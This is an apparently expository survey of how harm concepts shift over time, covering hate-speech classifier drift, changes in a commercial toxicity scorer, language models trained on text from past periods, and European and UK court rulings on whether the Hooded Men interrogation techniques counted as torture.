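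Judgments about harm and colour have no common unit, but researchers could divide each shift by how much people differ at a single date. If average scores on the Harm Concept Breadth Scale rose by 0.59 points by 2050, the concepts would have widened by one standard deviation of the scores in McGrath and Haslam's second American group. If the average boundary between blue and green moved by one step on a colour scale in the same period, and individuals' boundaries had a standard deviation of two steps, the shift would be half a standard deviation. The rise in harm scores and all the colour figures are invented. Both studies would have to keep their instructions, samples and recruitment the same, because the Himba and English studies show how easily a change in method can be mistaken for a change in concepts.

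## Hate-speech classifiers tested on later years

Researchers have directly measured how time affects one kind of value model, the hate-speech classifier. Building one starts with written guidelines. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers turned a platform's policy into a coding scheme, in which hate meant inciting violence against, or directly attacking, a group defined by features such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The researchers hid known examples in each batch and sent the batch back if a labeller missed them.

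Developers usually choose test posts at random, so they come from the same months as the training posts. A chronological test uses earlier posts for training and later ones for testing, which is closer to how a filter works once a website installs it.

Most studies report an F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags):

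F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### An early test on Italian tweets

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, mostly about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score for hateful tweets fell from 55.7 to 33.0 for the classifier built on a modern language model, and from 54.0 to 25.6 for the simpler one.

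*Drift Happens* (2026) names three changes that may have occurred between the years a classifier was trained on and the later years it is tested on. People may have begun to write about new topics or in new slang (covariate shift). Hateful posts may have become rarer or more common (label shift). Or labellers may have changed their criteria for what counts as hateful, so that an identical post gets a different label at a different date (concept drift). Only concept drift corresponds to concept creep.

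In the Italian study, hateful tweets fell from 32.5% of the September sample to 8.6% of the February one. In September the better classifier flagged 53.5% of the hateful tweets and, as its precision implies, about 17% of the others. If both rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful tweets alone would have lowered its F1 score to about 32, almost exactly its actual February score. Both rates rose, but their effects on the score roughly cancelled out.

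The change in the mix may be partly a change in labelling. The same pool of labellers judged every month's tweets, but the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years, and Florio and her co-authors suspected that this had made the labels inconsistent. Retraining on recent months raised the February score from 33.0 to 42.9, but recent tweets contain both the new topics and the new mix, so the gain does not show which mattered more.

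### New topics and new words

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, controlled for changes in the proportion of abusive posts over time. They sorted abusive and acceptable posts separately by date, then used the earliest 70% of each for training and the latest 15% of each for testing. They compared the results with those from a random split of the same posts.

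| Posts | Time covered | F1, random split | F1, chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |

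Performance generally fell more when the data covered a longer period, but it barely fell on the Chinese posts, which spanned eight years. Their collectors had searched for general terms such as "feminism", whereas the collectors of the first English set had also searched for a hashtag about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show. Tweets insulting its contestants appear mainly in the last part of that set, so the earlier part used for training contained few of their names. One classifier found 84.0% of the abusive tweets under the random split but 40.2% under the chronological one.

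Some of those misses are debatable. One tweet only calls a contestant a horrible person and hopes for her elimination, which many people would not consider sexist. But the late tweets were not inherently harder to classify. A chatbot model that the researchers did not train on any of the tweets scored 7.2 points higher on the late tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because the late ones contained more swearing.

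Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They used the moderators' decisions as labels, so a new house rule could have changed the labels. A classifier trained only on the first year scored 59.0 on the last eight months, compared with 63.2 for one trained on comments from the whole period. The F1 score fell by up to 31 points when they trained on one four-month block and tested on a later one, but fell little or not at all when they tested on an earlier one.

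This asymmetry suggests that new vocabulary caused most of the decline in performance. If the moderators had changed their criteria, classifiers trained on late decisions should also have done badly on early comments. But words such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus" could cause errors only in a classifier trained before the pandemic. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that developers can easily miss new vocabulary when it appears only in harmful posts, because the text as a whole may look much the same.

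### Results from 2025 and 2026

A large language model can judge posts without training on labelled examples, and its general training may include text from the years being tested. In *Hatevolution* (2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them language models used in this way, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 76.2 on the hateful posts of 2017 and 60.3 on those of 2022, although its training data ran to October 2023.

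The researchers did not try to separate the causes, but their results suggest that a change in the mix of posts could account for most of the fall in GPT-4o's score. One small model apparently never called any post hateful, so its score on acceptable posts depended only on how common they were. That score implies that hateful posts fell from about half of the 2017 sample to about 30% of the 2022 sample. If GPT-4o had flagged the same proportions of hateful and acceptable posts as in 2017, this change would have lowered its score to about 63.

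Di Bonaventura and her co-authors also isolated the effect of new words. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that detectors also did significantly worse on text written by GPT-4 and GPT-5 than by the older GPT-3.5.

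For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022 under one set of guidelines. A classifier trained on other tweets, from 2020 to early 2023, scored 88.4 on the 2022 tweets and 57.9 on those from 2013, a gap of 30.5 points. A classifier trained on tweets from every year had a gap almost as large, 26.3 points, scoring 90.3 on 2022 and 64.0 on 2013. On this comparison, distance in time accounts for only about 4 points of the first classifier's gap. The early tweets were harder for both classifiers, probably in part because their vocabulary was more varied.

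### When the criteria change

Suppose a website has 100 posts (the figures are invented). Ten are abusive under a narrow definition of abuse, and 25, including the same 10, are abusive under a broad one. A classifier has learned the narrow definition perfectly, and the website now tests it against labels based on the broad one.

| | Abusive under the broad definition | Acceptable under the broad definition |
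|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 10 | 0 |
| Classifier lets the post through | 15 | 75 |

The classifier agrees with the broad labels on 85 posts, so its accuracy is 85%, compared with 75% for a classifier that flagged nothing. It finds only 10 of the 25 abusive posts, a recall of 40%, and its F1 score is 57. A classifier that had learned the broad definition badly, missing 8 abusive posts and flagging 7 acceptable ones, would also be 85% accurate. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that makes mistakes from one that applies an older concept without error.

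All 15 errors are posts that the classifier let through, which hints at concept creep. But new topics can produce the same pattern. The English Twitter classifier found 40.2% of the late abusive tweets, probably because of a new topic, a cooking show, yet it was right about 88.0% of the tweets it flagged.

To isolate the effect of changed criteria, researchers have to apply the old and new definitions to the same posts, much as Fabiano and Haslam compared diagnoses of the same people under successive editions of the DSM. None of the classifier studies described so far did this. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), annotators relabelled existing posts under legal definitions of hate speech, and the researchers compared the share labelled hateful with the share under the original definitions. Because the posts are the same, new slang or a changed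 mix of posts cannot affect the comparison. However, the definitions were written for different purposes, and measuring drift would require guidelines from two dates.

Projects sometimes revise their guidelines midway, which makes it possible to test the effect of the change. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a project that first collected 2,209 German examples, then decided that only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries would count as protected. An expert adjusted the earlier labels to match. This made the dataset consistent, but measuring the effect of the revision also requires the old labels.

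Relabelling can also change the labels when the definition stays the same. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), three annotators independently rechecked 314 German newspaper comments on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the existing label. Using the original guidelines, they agreed with GPT-4o about 64% of the time. This raised the share of the test set labelled hateful from 20.7% to 25.2%. A study of drift would therefore need a control group that relabels the same posts under the old guidelines.

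New guidelines also do not guarantee that people will judge differently. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of internet users. That group's opinions moved partly towards the definition, but agreement among the users remained very low.

Comparing datasets that different teams made in different years is a poor way to measure change over time. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), classifiers that scored 80 to 82 on their own dataset fell to between 27 and 46 on several others, though the datasets were not chosen to differ in date. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech differ substantially in scope and threshold, and uneven sampling of posts adds to such losses. A researcher who compared a dataset from 2018 with one from 2024 could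 easily mistake these differences for change over those six years.

### A commercial scorer that changed without notice

Perspective API, a service from Google's parent company Alphabet, gives any text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Researchers often use it to test how rude or abusive a language model's output is. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, checked whether the API's scores had stayed the same. In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that other researchers had scored before September 2020.

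The number of openings scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The texts were identical, so neither new slang nor a different mix of them can explain the fall. The scorer had changed, in the opposite direction to concept creep. The fall does not mean people had become more tolerant of rudeness, because developers also retrain such systems to correct errors and biases. In 2026, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that Perspective still made errors, correctly flagging 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagging 508 harmless ones.

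The change affected published comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 models as each was added, so older models had scores from older versions of Perspective. When the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and her co-authors rescored the same outputs, and 13 models got a different toxicity score and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

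One method for making models less toxic, published a few months before the study, had a reported worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when its outputs were rescored with the newer version of Perspective. A later team that copied the published figure and scored its own method with the newer version could have claimed an improvement that came entirely from the change in Perspective. Perspective's maintainers say they cannot announce every update. Pozzobon and her co-authors recommend that researchers record the date of every score and rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

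### Written policies with dates

Some changes of criteria are public. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and loosened it. The changes allowed users, among other things, to call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would flag posts that the new rule permits. With the invented figures above, a classifier that applied the broad definition perfectly would again be 85% accurate when tested against narrow labels, but its 15 errors would all be acceptable posts that it flagged.

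Developers of chatbot safety filters also revise their lists of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that labels chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe, had six categories of harm in its first version (December 2023), eleven in its second (April 2024) and fourteen in its third (July 2024). Adding categories does not necessarily widen the concept of any one harm. For example, the second version split the first version's combined category of violence and hate.

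Retraining a classifier after every policy revision is slow, so some developers keep the criteria outside the model. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model that takes a policy and a post as input and predicts whether the post breaks the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses a library of decided cases, which the operator updates when a policy adds a label or changes what an existing label covers. If such a system applies policies accurately, an operator could run the same posts under the policies of 2024 and 2025 and count the decisions that differ.

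## Language models trained on text from one period

A hate-speech classifier learns what counts as hateful from labels, but a large language model learns much of what it knows about words before any training on labels, by predicting the next word in billions of passages. If writers in 1900 and 2020 used "cruelty" for different acts, what the model treats as cruelty will depend on how much text from each period its training included. Developers usually train on huge mixtures of text, so the share from each period is hard to work out. Some researchers have instead trained models on text from a single period, so that they can vary the period.

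### A model for each century

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *ProgressGym*. They feared that chatbots would reinforce the values of the people who trained them, and so entrench moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. If chatbots had existed before the abolition of slavery, for example, they might have helped to preserve it. The researchers wanted to find out whether a training method could keep up with moral change, or even anticipate it.

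"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English, from digitised books, early printed works and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, it further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to adapt, on that century's text, producing 18 models. It then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had picked out as timeless and free of moral opinion.

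To compare the models' values, the researchers took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and expanded them to 5,104, partly by having a language model write new ones. One question is whether a student who has missed an assignment would accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. The researchers asked the questions in several forms and averaged the probability that a model gave each answer. This gave each model a list of 19 scores. Five covered the "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, four covered general views of the world, and the rest covered moral rules such as not deceiving people. The researchers compared models by the cosine similarity of their lists, the measure described earlier for comparing sentences.

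Each century's model then stood in for the people of that century in three tasks. A separate model, the AI system being trained, learned century by century from the stand-ins' preferences between pairs of answers.

- In the following task, the AI system scores well if its values stay close to those of the current century (maximum score 8).
- In the prediction task, it scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries (maximum 45).
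- In the co-evolution task, the stand-in also learns from the AI system's answers, as people might learn from a chatbot. The score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries (maximum 45).

The researchers tried two kinds of training method. "Lifelong" methods train the system on the current century's preferences. "Extrapolative" methods forecast later preferences and train the system on the forecast. Suppose that people in one century prefer answer B to answer A, which the researchers record as −1, and people in the next prefer A, recorded as +1. The simplest forecast continues the line:

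forecast = 2 × current preference − previous preference = 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3

The training data for the new system then contain this pair three times, with A as the better answer. (This is the formula that the paper's appendix derives. The condition printed in its main text would only repeat the latest preference.)

The table shows the scores when the system learned directly from the pairs of answers and each century's training built on the last.

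| Method | Following (max. 8) | Prediction (max. 45) | Co-evolution (max. 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| current century's preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| forecast one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| forecast two centuries ahead, allowing for a curved trend | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not help on the prediction task, which the researchers had designed to reward it, but the more elaborate forecast scored best on co-evolution. The differences are small, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Scores varied much more with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. One such system scored 0.58 out of 8 on the following task. The low score may reflect damage from training rather than outdated morals, because the researchers gave a zero to any round in which training had left a model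 too damaged to give usable answers.

The prediction and co-evolution tasks reward a system for matching the beliefs of later centuries, whatever those beliefs were, although the researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. If the concept of abuse widened between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, a system would gain points for widening it too, even if the change was a mistake.

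### Stable morals or a weak measure

The century models' answers to questions about general views of the world usually differed more the further apart their centuries were. All nine models gave very similar answers to the moral-foundations questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic moral values have been relatively stable throughout history. They may be right, but several other explanations could also account for this result.

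The first is that the models were never very different. Meta had trained Llama 3 on modern text before the researchers added any old books, and a few gigabytes from one century may not have displaced what it had learned. The researchers had also instructed another language model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors in the old texts and translate old English into modern English. If that model rendered an old word for a beating as "abuse", it would have put a modern concept into a sixteenth-century text.

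Further training did have some effect. When asked how God and the king are related, the thirteenth-century model described God as the ultimate ruler, to whom the king is accountable. The twenty-first-century model's answer was that it depends on the culture and religion. But the thirteenth-century model's output also stated that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a subject of a medieval king.

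The measure may also hide differences, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar size. Suppose, with invented scores, that one model scores 0.6 for loyalty and 0.5 for fairness, and another scores 0.5 for loyalty and 0.6 for fairness. They rank the two values in opposite orders, yet their similarity is 0.98. The scores in the table are also hard to interpret, because a system that never updated its values might score nearly as well as those that did, and the table includes no such system for comparison.

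The questions could also produce stability. The researchers removed questions that depended on knowledge of a particular time, which may have excluded many of the topics on which people from different centuries disagree. Questions about moral foundations also tend to be general. A schoolmaster in 1700 and a teacher in 2020 might agree that protecting children from cruelty is very important, but disagree about whether caning a child is cruel. A questionnaire about how much harm matters could therefore miss concept creep completely.

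We could test whether the models reflect historical values by asking them about something on which opinion is known to have changed, such as whether one person may own another. If the seventeenth-century model gave much the same answer as the twenty-first-century one, we could learn little about history from their similarity on other questions. Qiu and colleagues trained a second set of models to try to capture historical values better, and compared them with a version of Llama 3 that had no extra historical training. They acknowledge that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

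### Training from scratch on old text

More recent projects avoid the problem of a modern starting point by training a new model only on old text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie, the largest such model they knew of, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

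They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. If talkie and its twin give different judgments on a case, the most likely reason is the difference in their training texts. Two models from different companies can differ in many other ways.

A project in Zurich has made several models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. With a series like this, researchers can give each model the same case and see at which cutoff the answer changes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913.

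A cutoff is hard to enforce because an old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such texts, but talkie still picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few stray facts probably matter little for moral concepts. A bigger problem is that a cutoff sets only the end of the period. A model trained on everything before 1931 has learned from the 1830s as well as the 1920s, so its concept of cruelty may be a blend that doesn't match how people understood cruelty in any one decade.

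*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well various models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records and textbooks. One test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the answer from the period than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

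| Model | Text | Filling gaps in a passage | Writing in a given role | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | before 1931 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | recent web pages | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | mostly modern | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with further training | mostly modern, then historical | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

The last two rows are relevant to ProgressGym, which also trained a modern model further on old text. Here the extra training brought Qwen, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, close to talkie at filling gaps, but it helped much less with writing in a given role and not at all with knowledge. A modern model can apparently pick up a period's style more easily than its outlook. However, style strongly affects these scores. Underwood and colleagues explain that modern models can do worse than chance because they assign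 a higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic phrasing.

### What talkie approves of

Evidence on the values of period models is often anecdotal. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one imitated a demographic analysis with invented figures. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice. The researchers note that the Galicia phrase names the topic, so the answers show only that the models can produce the prejudice of the period when prompted. They also checked how often the models mentioned an ethnic group in response to neutral prompts.

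Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) measured talkie's moral verdicts in *Time Machine Experiments*. They chose twelve topics from old opinion polls, including contraception, the death penalty, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high political office. They turned each poll question into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a judgment and a reason. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". The researchers drew 25 answers to each item and chose one to represent the model, usually from the majority side. They did the same with GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model.

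The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics, but that figure exaggerates how much moral judgments differ between the two periods in general. The researchers chose contested topics, some from a list that favoured questions on which public opinion had moved most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to take a side, because in 94 of 300 initial attempts it commented on the question instead of answering. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and spanking were divided, so a single answer does not represent them well.

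The researchers also compared talkie's answers on eight of the topics with the oldest available polls, and it sided with the majority on five. Someone answering at random would match five or more of the eight about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie reflects the opinions of its period. A mismatch is not strong evidence against this either, because polls of this kind began only in 1935 and some of the questions date from as late as the 1960s, by which time opinion may have changed.

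In the main part of the study, 240 people in Britain and the United States each talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who talked with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie changed people's view of the past even though it is doubtful how well it represents the past. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating it as a person from 1930 and suggest that future studies use its modern twin for comparison.

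The study measured whether the models approved of an act, not whether they would apply a harm word to it. A person might approve of spanking and condemn child abuse, because they do not count spanking as abuse. To test a harm word directly, researchers could describe a series of punishments from a light slap to a severe beating, and measure how probable the word "cruelty" is after each description. The word may be more common in old text in general, so they should compare how quickly its probability falls in each model as the punishments become milder. If it falls faster in talkie than in its twin, talkie has the narrower concept.

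### Traces of the present and gaps in the past

A model trained only to continue text converses poorly, so developers train it further to answer questions. This further training can introduce modern standards. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge talkie's answers. Later, they trained talkie on conversations between talkie and another Claude model. They say that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. An earlier, smaller version began to answer in lists, as many chatbots do.

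The judge was rating how well talkie followed instructions, so it may have affected talkie's style more than its values. A modern judge could still prefer an answer that treats a servant kindly, or rate an answer as unhelpful because it recommends a whipping. It is unclear how much this affects the twelve moral verdicts. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that the historical model had no instruction tuning, but in another they describe the system that participants used as instruction-tuned.

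For this stage of training, TypewriterLM instead learned from answers taken directly from historical documents. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that it was comparable to period models that had learned from modern models. Levine and colleagues hope to use period models as judges in future.

Better training would not solve the problem that only some people's words survive in print. Underwood and colleagues deliberately added female authors, a formerly enslaved man, and writers whose English books were published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. This bias could be serious for harm concepts. Schoolmasters published more about corporal punishment than the pupils they beat, and employers published more about discipline than their servants. If pupils and servants disagreed with them about what was cruel,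 a model trained on surviving text would mostly learn the views of the schoolmasters and employers. Someone who compared it with a modern model, trained partly on web posts by people of all kinds, might then mistake a difference between social groups for a change over time.

### The period that ordinary models reflect

An ordinary chatbot probably reflects recent standards. Most of its training text is recent, since people have written so much on the web. Its developers then train it on the preferences of present-day raters, and often on written guidelines that are periodically revised. The text spans many decades, but the preferences and guidelines can date from a single year. If a company widened the definition of harassment in its guidelines, its next model might apply the wider concept even if the training text had not changed.

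Yakura and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Participants tended to describe GPT-5.5 as familiar and in line with their own values, although some thought it had a liberal bias. These are impressions of one model, and they do not show which year's opinions it matches. To find out, researchers could give a model questions from a long-running survey without mentioning a date, and find the year whose results are closest to its answers. This would work best on topics where opinion has moved steadily in one direction. A model's answers could also be further along that trend than the results from any survey year, if its raters or guidelines were not typical of the public.

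*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares language models' descriptions of national cultures with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions since the 1980s. The comparison uses surveys from about 1999 to 2023 and countries with at least three of them. The models described countries at one date more accurately than they described the direction and speed of change. A model with this weakness might describe current attitudes to a harm correctly but give a misleading account of how people saw it twenty years earlier.

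A user could also ask a model to apply an older concept. Underwood and colleagues tested something close to this by having models write answers as a particular kind of author at a particular date. On a scale where authentic passages average 90, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most recent flagship, scored 71.4 on these writing tasks, compared with 32.9 for the version of talkie trained for conversation. Recent models also use the context they are given. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong author and date, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

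However, the models tended to caricature the past. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not have, and women were exaggeratedly pious. A model asked to play a headmaster of 1950 judging an incident might similarly make him more tolerant of violence than most headmasters were. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not reliably work either, according to a 2025 paper by Xin Gao and others that Yakura and colleagues cite.

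Models may be better at judging a case than at writing in character. When Underwood and colleagues showed recent models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. To test harm concepts, researchers could describe the joke at the meeting and ask a model whether it is bullying under three conditions: with no date, as a psychologist in the 1970s would have judged it, and under Olweus's written definition. A model that answers correctly only when given the definition can apply an old rule but can't identify which rule people used. The no-date answer would show which concept the model uses when the user doesn't specify one, as most users won't.

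## Torture rulings and the choice of which date's concept to use

In 1971 British security forces in Northern Ireland interrogated fourteen men, now known as the Hooded Men. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have kept to the European Convention on Human Rights, held that the interrogation methods were not torture. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court thought they probably would be torture by current standards, though the known facts had hardly changed. Anyone who builds a value model faces the same difficulty when people at different times would classify the same act differently, and the courts have had to explain how they dealt with it.

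### The five techniques and the ruling of 1978

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) describes five techniques that interrogators used in combination over several days. They put a bag over each man's head, kept him in a room with a loud hissing noise, deprived him of sleep, restricted his food and drink, and made him stand spreadeagled against a wall, on his toes, with most of his weight on his fingers. Investigators found that one man spent a total of 23 hours at the wall and another spent 29. Both lost weight and developed acute psychiatric symptoms during the interrogation, but the techniques themselves left no physical injury.

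| Date | Who judged the techniques | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Compton Committee, appointed by the UK government | physical ill-treatment, but not brutality |
| 1972 | majority of the Parker Committee, also appointed by the government | morally acceptable with safeguards |
| 1972 | Lord Gardiner, the minority on the same committee | morally unjustifiable, even in an emergency |
| 1976 | European Commission of Human Rights | inhuman treatment and torture (unanimous) |
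| 1978 | European Court of Human Rights | inhuman and degrading (16 votes to 1), but not torture (13 to 4) |
| 2021 | UK Supreme Court | probably torture by the standards of 2021 |

Article 3 of the Convention forbids both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and it allows no exceptions. The techniques were therefore unlawful under either label, and the judges had only to decide how strongly to condemn them.

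The Commission, which at that time investigated cases before the Court heard them, judged the techniques by their effect on the mind. Used together, they cut a man off from his senses and attacked his will to resist, in order to get information from him. The Commission saw them as a modern version of the systematic torture of earlier times. It conceded that poor sleep or a restricted diet alone might not breach Article 3. It could not establish how long the psychiatric effects lasted, because the experts disagreed, but it did not think this affected the verdict. The British government, which had already banned the techniques, did not dispute the finding of torture and told the Court that it would never use them again.

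The Court reached a different verdict on the same facts because it applied a different criterion. It held that torture differs from inhuman treatment mainly in the intensity of the suffering, and that the word "torture" attaches a "special stigma" to deliberate treatment that causes "very serious and cruel suffering". In its view, the five techniques did not cause suffering that intense. The Court did not explain how it measured the suffering or why the suffering fell short.

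Some judges disagreed with the majority, which had cited a 1975 UN General Assembly declaration that called torture an aggravated form of cruel treatment. Judge Zekia pointed out that the same declaration defined torture as "severe" pain or suffering and did not require it to be extreme. He also thought the victim's condition was relevant. If someone knocked down a sick old man and kicked him for hours, Zekia would call it torture, but he might regard the same treatment of a wrestler as rough handling. In his separate opinion, Judge Evrigenis also rejected the majority's view of the five techniques (Evrigenis, 1978).

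The Court also considered a case that is easier to compare with later ones. In the autumn of 1971, police officers beat and kicked prisoners during questioning at Palace Barracks, an army camp near Belfast. One man had injuries that the Commission called "massive" and spent three weeks in a prison hospital wing. The Court classed the beatings as inhuman treatment but held by 14 votes to 3 that they were not torture, again because the suffering was not severe enough.

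### How the Court lowered its threshold

In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the Court dealt with another case of police beatings. French officers had questioned Ahmed Selmouni, a drug suspect, over several days in November 1991. They hit him so often that the marks covered almost his whole body. They also dragged him by the hair and threatened him with a blowlamp and then a syringe, and one of them urinated on him. The French government cited the 1978 judgment to argue that this was not torture.

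The Court held that it was. It described the Convention as a living instrument that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions, and added that acts once classed as inhuman and degrading "could be classified differently in future". It explained that people expected increasingly high standards of human rights protection, so judges had to be firmer about breaches.

The judges kept the 1978 wording, including the special stigma and the very serious and cruel suffering, but accepted less severe treatment as meeting it. The comparison with Palace Barracks is not exact, because Selmouni was also humiliated and threatened. But in both cases officers repeatedly beat prisoners to make them talk, and the Court found torture only in the later one. This is vertical creep, and it is unusual because the judges announced that they were lowering the threshold.

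The judges' reason, that standards have risen, explains why the Court judged differently but does not show that the new threshold is the right one. Of the three readings of widening discussed for prejudice and racism, the ruling comes closest to a deliberate revision, because the judges did not say that their predecessors had overlooked some fact about suffering.

### Leaving the old ruling in place

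In June 2014 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ showed a documentary about the Hooded Men that drew on British government files. Ireland then asked the Court to revise the 1978 judgment and call the techniques torture. It argued that a psychiatrist, identified only as Dr L., had misled the Commission when he testified that their effects were minor and short-lived. The files suggested that he had found serious lasting effects in other men he examined for the government. Ireland also argued that the British government had withheld information.

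In *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights voted six to one to reject the request to revise its 1978 judgment. The judges doubted that the files proved Dr L. had misled anyone. They added that proof would not have helped, because the Court revises a final judgment only if a new fact would have changed the outcome. The 1978 judges had not mentioned long-term effects in their reasoning, so nobody could show that better evidence about those effects would have changed their decision.

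Long-term effects became an explicit part of the Court's test for torture only in later cases, so the new evidence might have mattered under the current concept. The judges refused to apply that concept. They held that a request for revision cannot be used to review an old case in the light of later rulings, because people must be able to rely on a final judgment. As Amnesty International (2018) stressed, the decision does not mean that the techniques fall outside today's legal definition of torture.

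Ireland told the Court that the governments of Israel and the United States had relied on the ruling, in 1999 and 2002, to classify their own conduct as less than torture. According to EachOther's *The Five Techniques*, the Bush administration's legal memos on interrogation cited the techniques, and British soldiers used them again in Iraq in 2003, where a prisoner called Baha Mousa died. The British government had argued that revising the judgment would serve no purpose because the case law had moved on, but a lawyer who wanted a narrow definition of torture could still quote the old judgment.

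The question reached the UK Supreme Court after one of the men and the daughter of another challenged a police decision. According to the court's press summary, the Northern Irish police had decided in October 2014 that there was not enough evidence to justify investigating whether the government had authorised torture. The judges thought the treatment would probably count as torture by "the standards of 2021", in the words RTÉ quotes. The Journal reports that they also described it as deliberate policy with ministerial authorisation, and quashed the police decision.

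Although the judges said in their judgment how people would classify the act in 2021, they declined to decide the case on that basis. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *One date to rule them all* (2022), they noted the difficulty that the Strasbourg court had ruled in 1978 that the act was not torture, and called the standards of 2021 "strictly irrelevant" to the point they were deciding.

### Four targets for a value model

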